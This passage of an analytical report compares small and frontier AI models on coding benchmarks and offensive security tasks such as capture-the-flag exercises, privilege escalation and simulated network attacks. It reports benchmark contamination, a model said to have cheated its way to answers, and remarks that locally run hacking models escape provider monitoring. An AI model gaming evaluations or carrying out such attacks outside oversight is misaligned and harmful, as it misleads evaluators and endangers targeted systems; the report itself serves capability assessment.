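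The gain from the second stage could mean that the model had come to understand code better, or that it had learned to use feedback during the test. To find out, Ludwig and colleagues barred the finished 32B model from running code. It scored 57.7%, almost exactly what it had scored before the second stage. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on having feedback at the time of the test. Training had taught the model to use a feedback loop, but this did not make up for losing the loop. (Some of the gain may come simply from having access to execution. Measuring that share would require letting the SWE-ZERO model run code too.)

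The change in behaviour fits this interpretation. SWE-ZERO training examples typically last 10 to 30 steps, while SWE-HERO examples typically last 20 to 60, because in those the agent writes tests, runs them and goes back to its fix. The finished model copies this pattern, using more steps and tokens than the SWE-ZERO model, and its advantage is clearest on the hardest tasks.

Larger models gain much more from the same access to code execution. Ludwig and colleagues tested several models with and without it on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in other programming languages.

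| Model | Verified, no execution | Verified, with execution | Multilingual, no execution | Multilingual, with execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-HERO 32B | 57.7% | 62.2% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (the teacher) | 59.4% | 69.6% | 44.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 71.3% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 57.2% | 74.1% |

The small model is within about two points of its teacher on both benchmarks without execution, but with execution it is more than seven points behind on the first and more than ten on the second. On the multilingual tasks, execution added only 1.9 points (about six tasks) to the 32B model's score and slightly lowered the 14B model's. All the training examples were in Python, so the small models may have learned to use feedback mainly in that language. Here, giving every model the same feedback loop widened the gap between small and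 large models, which agrees with Arimbur's finding that stronger models repair more of their failures.

### Why SWE-bench Verified overstates the catch-up

Small models released later in 2026 have overtaken all of these research models. Alibaba Cloud reports 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.6-27B. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, lists 76.0% for Muse Glimmer-30B and 66.6% for Google's Gemma4-31B. Zhao and colleagues list 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2, which were leading closed models in late 2025. Judged by this benchmark alone, a model that fits on a gaming card is about level with the leading closed models of a few months earlier.

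SWE-bench Verified can no longer support that conclusion. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description did not mention, and others checked for features it did not specify.

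If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models were three points below that in February. They had almost no room to score higher, so small models' scores would have moved closer to theirs even if the true difference in ability had stayed the same.

Some models had learned about the tasks in training, because the tasks come from public projects and AI developers train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning drew the parameter from its memory of the project's release notes. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of the original human-written fixes. OpenAI did not check small models for this. They can memorise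 less text, but they are trained on much of the same public code.

An agent can also find the answer during the test, because a project's version history may contain the later repair. All three research groups removed that history or blocked the commands that display it. Zhao and colleagues also excluded every project in the benchmark from their training tasks. These measures don't affect what the original model saw in pre-training. That exposure can't by itself explain the rise from 22.0% to 64.0%, since it was the same at both scores, but training may have helped the model use what it already remembered.

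A model can be fitted to a benchmark without having seen any of its answers. The training tasks closely imitate SWE-bench, with Python projects, written issue reports and the same two kinds of test. The multilingual results give some idea of how much the scores depend on this similarity. MiniMax-M2.5 scores 6 points lower on the multilingual benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified, and the teacher scores 15 points lower. SWE-HERO 32B drops by 18 points, and the version trained only on the 13,200 Python examples with execution drops by 25. Much of what these small models learned carries over to other languages, but less than in the larger models.

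### Harder and newer tests

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It has longer tasks from larger projects, and the leading score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults raise scores because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass, unlike the faults that limit scores on SWE-bench Verified.

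Qwen corrected the faulty tasks it found in SWE-bench Pro and tested its rivals' models again. Its August 2026 model cards leave out SWE-bench Verified altogether. They allow a comparison between Qwen3.8-27B and three closed models that were at or near the frontier that month:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenSWEBench | 79.0 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 86.3 |
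| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro, corrected | 61.7 | 69.2 | 64.6 | 80.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3 | 69.4 | – | – |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because the scaffolds vary and scores differ between sources. On DeepSWE, the closed models' scores are the better of two scaffolds' results, while the small model's score comes from one scaffold. Fable 5's Terminal-Bench score is 84.6 in this table and 88.0 in Moonshot AI's.

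The larger differences are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the small model by 3 points on SWE-bench Pro but by 31 on DeepSWE. On NL2Repo-Bench, where an agent has to write a whole project from a description, the small model is 27 points behind Opus 4.8. DeepSWE describes its tasks as long and original, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in public code. We can't tell from the scores whether the length or the originality contributes more to the gap.

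The older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had come to badly understate the gap between small models and the frontier. Qwen3.6-27B was less than four points below February's best score on it, but scores 13.3 on DeepSWE.

The gap on DeepSWE is also changing quickly. Qwen's 27B model roughly tripled its score between versions 3.6 and 3.8, and its largest model went from 21.6 to 56.6 between versions 3.7 and 3.8. The fact that models of such different sizes improved together suggests that Qwen changed its training data or methods. The models may have become better at long programming tasks in general, or Qwen may have trained them on tasks that resemble DeepSWE's.

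There is some reason to suspect tuning of that kind. The small model comes closest to the frontier on QwenSWEBench, which Qwen built, and beats GPT-5.6 Sol there. The contrast is similar for office work. On Qwen's own CoWorkBench, Qwen reports 70.7 for the small model, against 75.9 for Fable 5. On JobBench, which Qwen did not build, the scores are 33.4 and 57.4. A company naturally trains its models for the kinds of work it chooses to test, even if it keeps the test questions out of the training data. Qwen's tests may also be easier, which would bring the top scores closer together.

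Vaguer instructions do not widen the gap in the same way. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark tasks with 718 requests that real users had sent to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The researchers then rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro to match the real requests, leaving the code and tests unchanged.

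All seven models that Kim and colleagues tried did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The strongest lost more points than the weakest, so the range between them narrowed from 19.8 points to 15.8. Relative losses were similar, at 10% to 16% of each model's original score. They tested neither the leading closed models nor any of the small models discussed here, so the results are only indirect evidence about the gap between those two groups. The results do suggest that benchmark scores overestimate everyday performance for both strong and weak models.

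Most of the loss on bug reports came from leaving out how the program ought to behave. When Kim and colleagues removed the sentence describing this, the share of bugs that four models solved fell by 8 percentage points on average. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the details of the user's system made little difference. An agent can often reproduce a bug by running the code, but it can't learn what the user wanted instead that way.

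## Experiments with feedback on cybersecurity tasks

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why hacking suits a feedback loop. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, so the loop has a reliable check for success. A successful attack can also earn enough money to pay for many failed ones.

The researchers, at Princeton University and the University of California, Irvine, tested how much a small model could improve on security tasks with a small budget and no help from people or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the 2024 model that SWE-Master also started from. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students and were capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which the agent has to recover a hidden string. They used 54 tasks for preparation and tested the agent on another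 36.

The experiments compared five ways of using computing time. The agent could make more attempts at a task or take more steps within each attempt. After a failure, the model could rewrite the task instructions for its next attempt. Before the test, the model could train on its own successes at the preparation tasks, or redesign the agent's workflow and keep the version that scored best.

The computing budget was eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a total cost of less than $36. The best of the five methods raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms. The baseline was 58% with one attempt per task, so the improved rate was above 81%, a gain of at least 23 percentage points, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

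Some of the gain comes from having more chances, since the baseline allowed one attempt and the improved score (pass@k) allowed several. Repeating the task unchanged brought a large gain. Rewriting the instructions after each failure brought a larger one, which suggests that the model learned something from its failures.

Giving the agent more steps had diminishing returns because it often got stuck repeating the same command, much as the small models in Verma's experiments resubmitted the same program. Training on just 33 successful attempts improved results on new tasks, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

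The 36 test tasks are easy by the standards of security work. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on three sets of CTF tasks in a different scaffold. With one attempt per task, it solved 68.1% of a school-level set, 4.7% of a university-level set and 10.0% of a set from professional competitions. A gain on tasks the model usually solves is weak evidence about tasks it almost always fails. The model is also two years old, so the 40% is better evidence that a cheap loop can matter than of how much a loop adds today.

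### Finding a weakness and using it

In privilege escalation, an attacker who has an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain full control of it. This task is closer to what real attackers do. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna published two studies of it in 2026, using the same 12 test cases.

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) builds on earlier results in which small open-weight models solved only 8% to 16% of Linux privilege escalation cases, while leading cloud models solved about 80%. In its experiments, each case was a separate virtual machine with one planted weakness. Every model got three tries at each case, with up to 40 rounds per try, and a case counted as solved if any try succeeded. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, solved one case each, or 8%.

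Logs from such runs show that the small models received feedback but used it poorly. They tried commands more or less at random, repeated them, and kept searching after the output had revealed something they could use.

Probst and colleagues then added five known techniques, such as making the models analyse each result before choosing the next command. Separately, they gave the models a one-line hint for each case. The hint pointed to the part of the system that contained the weakness but did not explain how to exploit it.

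| Model | Neither | Hints only | Techniques only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 8 | – | – |

With both hints and the techniques, the small models solved eight of the 12 cases (67%), the same as GPT-4o with hints alone. The small models therefore had more help in this comparison. In earlier work, a professional human tester solved 75% of the cases without hints and 91% with them.

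Probst and colleagues conclude that the main constraint was finding the weakness, not using it. With the techniques in place, hints took both small models from two cases to eight. Without the techniques, the same hints added one case for Llama 3.1 8B and none for Qwen2.5 7B, which several times found the right part of the system but then did nothing useful there. The small models therefore needed both the hints and the techniques. The test was small, so differences of a single case mean little.

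Probst and colleagues suggest that defenders could also exploit these weaknesses by hiding information that would help an intruder search, and by planting decoys on which a repetitive model would waste time.

Other agents have trouble with searching too. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on realistic CTF challenges and gave partial credit for progress. The best agent reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. It did worst on tasks that called for an unusual discovery or a long series of adjustments.

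*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen models on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. The models received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that would make the program crash. A server ran each input and returned the result. In almost every run that the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the faulty function and explained the problem correctly. In the failed runs, the model did not manage to turn that explanation into an input that crashed the program.

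Each model attempted each task three times. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs, and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation succeeded in 18. The larger model succeeded in 19 when its weights were stored at four bits to fit on a gaming card, so the compression did no measurable harm. Every model solved most of the six easier tasks, but the four harder ones needed a 27B model. All the models had feedback, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

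Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B each succeeded in 21 runs, although the newer model scores three times as high on the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Ten tasks are too few to rule out an improvement, but that gain did not obviously carry over to this kind of security work.

The two sets of results are consistent, because the models in Vienna had to search a whole machine, while in the CyberGym tasks someone else had already found the flaw. Many real attackers also start with a flaw that someone else has found, since a published description helps them in much the same way as the hints helped the models in Vienna. The description remains useful until people install the patch.

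### Training small models for security tasks

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B, a newer model about half the size of the earlier ones, on the same 12 Vienna cases. They first trained it to imitate successful attempts by a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then used reinforcement learning. Both stages used practice machines whose passwords, file names and other details differed from those of the test machines, so the model could not simply memorise solutions.

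Each model then made ten runs at every case, 120 in all, with a limit of 20 rounds per run.

| Model | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | 0.3 cents |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | 0.2 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | 1.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | 2.9 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | 0.5 cents |
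| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 17.6 cents |

The small trained model succeeded in 112 of its 120 runs. Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model when the tests ran in spring 2026, succeeded in all of its runs. With a limit of five rounds, the small model did better, succeeding in 78.3% of runs compared with Claude's 66.7%. The small model had practised this kind of task, and its training favoured quick solutions, which probably explains its faster start.

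Claude's lead may be larger than the 6.7-point gap. Its score was perfect, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder a task it could have handled. The best models also had almost no room to score higher on SWE-bench Verified.

All eight of the small model's failures came from one of the 12 cases. Ten of the others involved kinds of weakness that it had practised on, and it could already solve the eleventh before training. The researchers had deliberately kept the failed case's kind of weakness out of the training, and the model solved that case in only two of ten runs. Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training, solved it in all ten.

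The average of 93.3% therefore depends heavily on how many unfamiliar cases the test contains. If six cases had been unfamiliar instead of one, and the model had done equally badly on each, its average would have been 60%. One case can't establish a general failure rate, but it shows that a specialised small model can be close to the frontier on familiar weaknesses and far behind a larger model without that specialised training on a new one.

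Imitation accounted for 38 of the 52 points gained, and reinforcement learning for the other 14. In SWE-Master, reinforcement learning accounted for a much smaller share of the gain. The model could learn more from its own attempts at privilege escalation, perhaps because the task is much narrower than repairing software and has a clearer signal of success.

Much of the progress since the first Vienna study came before any of this training. Untrained Qwen3 4B succeeded in 40.8% of single runs, whereas the older models, with about twice as many parameters, solved only one case in 12 even with three tries and twice as many rounds. The instructions account for some of the difference. When Normann and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with minimal ones, the untrained model's success rate fell to about 22%. The trained model was much steadier, scoring between 88.3% and 91.7% in a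 rerun with three versions of the instructions, slightly below its original result.

The training cost about $121. At the prices in the table, recovering that cost would take roughly 700 successes if the alternative is Claude, and about 47,000 if it is the teacher model, which did almost as well as Claude for half a cent. Where the model can run matters more than the cost. The teacher's weights take up about 160 gigabytes, while the trained model needs about 8 and fits on a gaming card, where no hosting provider can monitor its use.

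CTF-Dojo covers a wider range of security tasks. Zhuo and colleagues built it from 658 CTF exercises that software can run and check. They collected 486 successful attempts by two large open-weight models and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to imitate them. They tested the models on 323 other tasks, with one attempt at each. The 32B model's success rate rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, the 14B model's from 20.1% to 25.7%, and the 8B model's from 13.3% to 18.9%.

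| Test | Level | Qwen3-32B | After training | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | School | 65.9% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | University | 4.7% | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Professional | 5.0% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| All 323 tasks | | 22.0% | 31.9% | 39.0% |

Half of the 32B model's gain came from the school-level tasks, where it almost caught up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading closed model of early 2025. On the harder sets, its success rate was still less than 60% of Claude's. Its large relative gain on Cybench was an increase from two solved tasks to seven.

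The trained model also outscored both of its teachers, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5%. It had learned only from their successful attempts, some of which they made with the help of human-written solutions. Its training examples were therefore better than the teachers' usual work, and part of its skill came from people rather than feedback.

A related method called Cyber-Zero did slightly better at the same size, reaching 33.4%, but it used 9,464 simulated attempts in which no code ran. Ludwig and colleagues found a similar trade-off in software repair.

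Training of this kind can also use real software flaws. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes an open-weight model, OpenAegis, that learned from checked examples based on published vulnerabilities. It solved 58.1% of CyberGym's tasks in a single attempt with a one-hour limit.

### Learning from failure or trying again

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) compared learning from failure with plain repetition on security tasks. The four open-weight models it tested have between 230 billion and 1 trillion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that fit on a gaming graphics card.

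Both conditions allowed up to 16 attempts per task. In one, the same simple agent made each attempt separately. In the other, the model read the record of a failed attempt, diagnosed what had gone wrong and revised the agent before the next attempt. The revisions could change the agent's instructions, its background knowledge and the way it handled the output of its commands. The system kept several versions of the agent going at once and dropped the less promising ones.

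The tasks came from NYU CTF Bench, AutoPenBench (33 exercises in breaking into test systems) and CVE-Bench (40 real flaws in web applications). Fan and colleagues ran CVE-Bench twice, once with a description of each flaw and once without.

Repeating attempts without revising the agent soon helped little. Across all the models and tests, going from one attempt to four added 6.7 points on average, but going from four to 16 added only 1.4. Revising the agent after failures led to a score 13.6 points higher than 16 attempts without revision. The revised agent solved one task that only 4.1% of the 1,096 teams in the original competition had solved. On that task, the unrevised agent spent its whole allowance on an approach that could not work, while the revised agent found a different one.

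These gains depend on how the agent uses its failures. In a simpler version, the model kept notes on each target and consulted them on later attempts. Based on the numbers of tasks solved, this beat 16 plain attempts by only about 4 points on average, and in some cases it did worse. The plain agent was also deliberately basic, which left plenty of room for improvement. Still, the revised agents outscored the best human-designed agents for each benchmark by an average of 14 points, although the human-designed agents had only four attempts.

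The experiment also shows whether learning from failure helps weaker models catch up. Kimi-K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, was the strongest of the four models, and Qwen3-235B was generally among the weakest. The table gives Kimi's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Test | Lead with 16 plain attempts | Lead with revision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPenBench | 36.3 | 9.1 |
| CVE-Bench, flaw not described | 5.0 | 5.0 |
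| CVE-Bench, flaw described | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 19.3 | 25.5 |

On AutoPenBench, Qwen went from solving 8 tasks to solving 21, while Kimi went from 20 to 24. Kimi had fewer tasks left to solve, but that doesn't fully explain its smaller gain, because Qwen solved about half of its remaining tasks and Kimi solved less than a third.

NYU CTF Bench has nearly six times as many tasks, and the stronger model gained more there. With full revision, Kimi, the stronger model, went from 76 solved tasks to 105, and Qwen went from 39 to 56. The simple notes brought Kimi to 83 and Qwen to 55, so only Kimi did much better with full revision than with notes. The changes on CVE-Bench are too small to favour either side, since a single task there is worth 2.5 points.

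A fair comparison also requires similar computing budgets, which equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee. Revision used 17.5% fewer tokens than plain repetition on average, partly because both methods stopped as soon as they solved a task and revision solved more tasks. On NYU CTF Bench, however, two of the four models used about 5% more tokens with revision.

The token totals are sums over the attempts, so they may omit the tokens the model used to diagnose failures and rewrite the agent. Those extra tokens would have to equal about a fifth of the tokens in the attempts to cancel the average saving. Even if there were more, giving plain repetition more tokens would probably not have closed the gap, since the last 12 plain attempts had added so little.

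*Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) is the closest comparison for small models. Nordio and Lotto tested two versions of Google's Gemma 4, E2B and E4B, which can run in less than 6 gigabytes of memory. The tasks came from the same school competition that Wei and colleagues used. If a first attempt failed, a second agent running the same model planned a new one, read a summary of the result and planned again.

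| Method | E2B solved | E2B tokens per task | E4B solved | E4B tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain attempts | 20% | 4,799 | 31% | 5,262 |
| Three plain attempts | 22% | 7,136 | 35% | 7,941 |
| Four plain attempts | 23% | 9,400 | 38% | 10,875 |
| Five plain attempts | 25% | 11,815 | 41% | 13,473 |
| Planning after failures | 19% | 8,031 | 39% | 8,653 |

Planning solved about three percentage points more tasks than plain attempts would have solved with the same number of tokens for the larger E4B, but about three points fewer for E2B. Nordio and Lotto also report that the tasks E4B solved with planning but failed without it made up 18.5% of all tasks, but that figure compares planning with a single plain attempt.

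Three points is a small difference, and these are easy tasks. As in Arimbur's coding experiments, the stronger model made better use of its failures. The smaller Gemma model did better when it ignored its failures and started again.

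## Where feedback stops helping

A feedback loop works best when an agent knows what to test, gets a result within seconds and loses nothing by failing. Most coding and security exercises meet all three conditions. Real attacks meet them less fully, and laboratory science hardly meets them at all.

### Knowing where to look

In April 2026 Anthropic showcased several old flaws that its restricted model Mythos had found in widely used software. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, then gave some of the same code to cheaper models. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, describes the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

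One test gave eight models a function from the operating system FreeBSD that contained a 17-year-old flaw. Each model received only that function and a short explanation of where the function's data came from, and answered once without tools. All eight spotted the flaw. At least three (GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B) are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

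A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. After publication, a reader found that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired function. AISLE then gave six models both versions of the function, three times each. Every model found the flaw in all three runs, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repair every time. Three models, including GPT-OSS-20b, called the repaired code vulnerable in every run. Fort thinks the prompt was partly responsible because it encouraged the models to look for flaws.

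The models had also explained the cause of the original flaw correctly, so they weren't just guessing. They could recognise the flaw when someone showed it to them. Searching a large program also means dismissing thousands of sound functions. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model finds every flaw but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, it raises about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

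In its next test, AISLE didn't tell the model where to look. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how the company ran GPT-5.4 nano, a cheap closed model, over all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The model examined each file separately, then reviewed its own findings in several rounds. It could search the rest of the code for text, but it never ran any code.

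AISLE also tried this method with open-weight models on the one file that contained the showcased flaw. The table gives the number of correct runs out of three.

| Model | Function alone, flawed | Function alone, repaired | Whole file, flawed | Whole file, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The new method ended GPT-OSS-20b's false alarms about this flaw, but both small models now missed the flaw in some runs. The last column counts only false alarms about the showcased flaw, so a run could report other nonexistent flaws in the same file and still count as correct.

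There were probably many other false alarms. Hundreds of findings from the kernel remained after the review rounds, and AISLE used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The project cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent sorting the results.

In clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who teaches a course on such methods repeated the scan with small models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Gemma 4 31B reported 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the showcased flaw. Missing that flaw was bad luck, because Gemma found it in all 17 further scans of the same file. The false alarms were a more lasting problem. An extra round, in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, cut the 30 findings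 to five, which a person still had to check.

Running the code could remove many of these false alarms. A reported flaw is a prediction that some input will make the program misbehave, and a crash can confirm it without relying on the model's judgment. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos credits the software around the model for the discovery of new flaws with commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Nohl points out in *Beyond Fable* that Provos confirmed the best-known result by running code, but obtained it with Claude models and used GLM 5.1 on a different target.

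A scanner that kept only findings confirmed by a crash would also discard some real flaws. The small models in the CyberGym experiments often explained a flaw correctly but failed to trigger it, so a run without a crash doesn't show that the code is sound.

Nohl's own experiments relied on a larger model to direct the search. For a review of a financial app, a frontier model in the cloud wrote a plan from a list of files and other outlines of the app, and divided the work into narrow steps for a small model. The plan helped the small model in roughly the same way as the hints in the Vienna experiments. The small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B running on a laptop, reported 49 possible flaws, compared with 43 from Claude Opus 4.6. These are raw counts, so they don't show that the small model was as accurate.

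Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, and Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, advertises it as a match for Mythos. To its credit, AISLE published its transcripts and its unflattering results on repaired code. Its tests do show that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws, and that a modest budget can partly make up for not knowing where to look, provided someone sorts the findings.

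Better models have moved this limit further. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives models goals to achieve on real software and hardware in which it has planted no flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group. The comparison included no small models.

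### Long chains of steps

An attack on a company network can take dozens of steps, many of which depend on access gained earlier. An agent that can't get past one step receives no feedback about the steps that depend on it.

AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run, and most results are averages of ten runs. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5.

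After GLM-5.2 stalled, more tokens brought little progress, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much. AISI can't say why it stalled. The model may have lacked the security skill for a particular step or failed to sustain a long plan. The average curve would flatten either way, whether most runs met the same obstacle or failed in different places.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion parameters, nearly twenty times what fits on a gaming card. Irregular also found that the model did best on short, well-defined tasks. A small model would presumably stall earlier on The Last Ones, but AISI's comparison did not include one.

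GLM-5.3, the next version, has gone further on long attacks. In October, Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that required a model to choose a route, coordinate dependent steps and recover from failed approaches. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios from the same benchmark, though the two sets of scenarios may have differed.

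Closed models have improved very quickly on AISI's ranges. An early version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a newer version did so in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much stronger protections, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

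On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive had expected it to go unsolved for much longer.

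Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than GLM-5.2's allowance on the much easier range, so budget size can't explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GLM-5.2.

The successful models used feedback to form hypotheses about the protected systems and design experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned from different machines and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol had a good record on long attacks, having nearly finished The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It had the same kind of feedback as the successful models but still could not solve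 Zero Energy.

Some conditions made Zero Energy easier than a well-defended company network. A router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and it tested the models without their usual safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack.

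### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

A resettable environment lets an agent start again from exactly the same point. Someone with a copy of a program can crash it a thousand times and restart it each time. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is not resettable, because each failure changes what the next attempt can do. (Researchers often call such environments "stateful" and resettable ones "non-stateful".)

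Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one full attempt in an environment that can't be reset. The agent still sees the result of each step and can change its approach, but it can't return to an earlier state after a bad choice. Collecting more feedback may also be risky, because each command could set off an alarm.

One attempt is a useful simplification, but not every failure ends an attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of triggering an alarm that stops the attacker for good. If the attempts are otherwise independent and unlimited, the chance of eventual success is

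p / (p + (1 − p)d)

This formula has the same form as the one for an imperfect checker, with alarms in place of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The table shows its results for a weak agent and a stronger one, each with up to 20 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | No alarms | Alarm after 20% of failures | Alarm after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 83% | 50% |

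Alarms hurt the weak agent much more because it depends on retries for most of its success. Small models gained a lot from repeated attempts in the CTF experiments, where failure had no penalty. They would lose much of that gain against a target that reacts.

Real defenders vary widely in how often they react. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had its own staff attack two organisations in the same way at the same time, with results published in August 2026. At one, a water company, staff noticed the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 20 minutes, in one case within two. At the other, a government body, nobody responded, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

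Starks (2026) writes in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water company stopped the attempts from going further. But IntelFusions reports that CISA's team took over the main Windows network at both organisations. A quick response can undo an attacker's progress and force a new approach, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will fail. At the government body, an agent could have made many mistakes without consequences.

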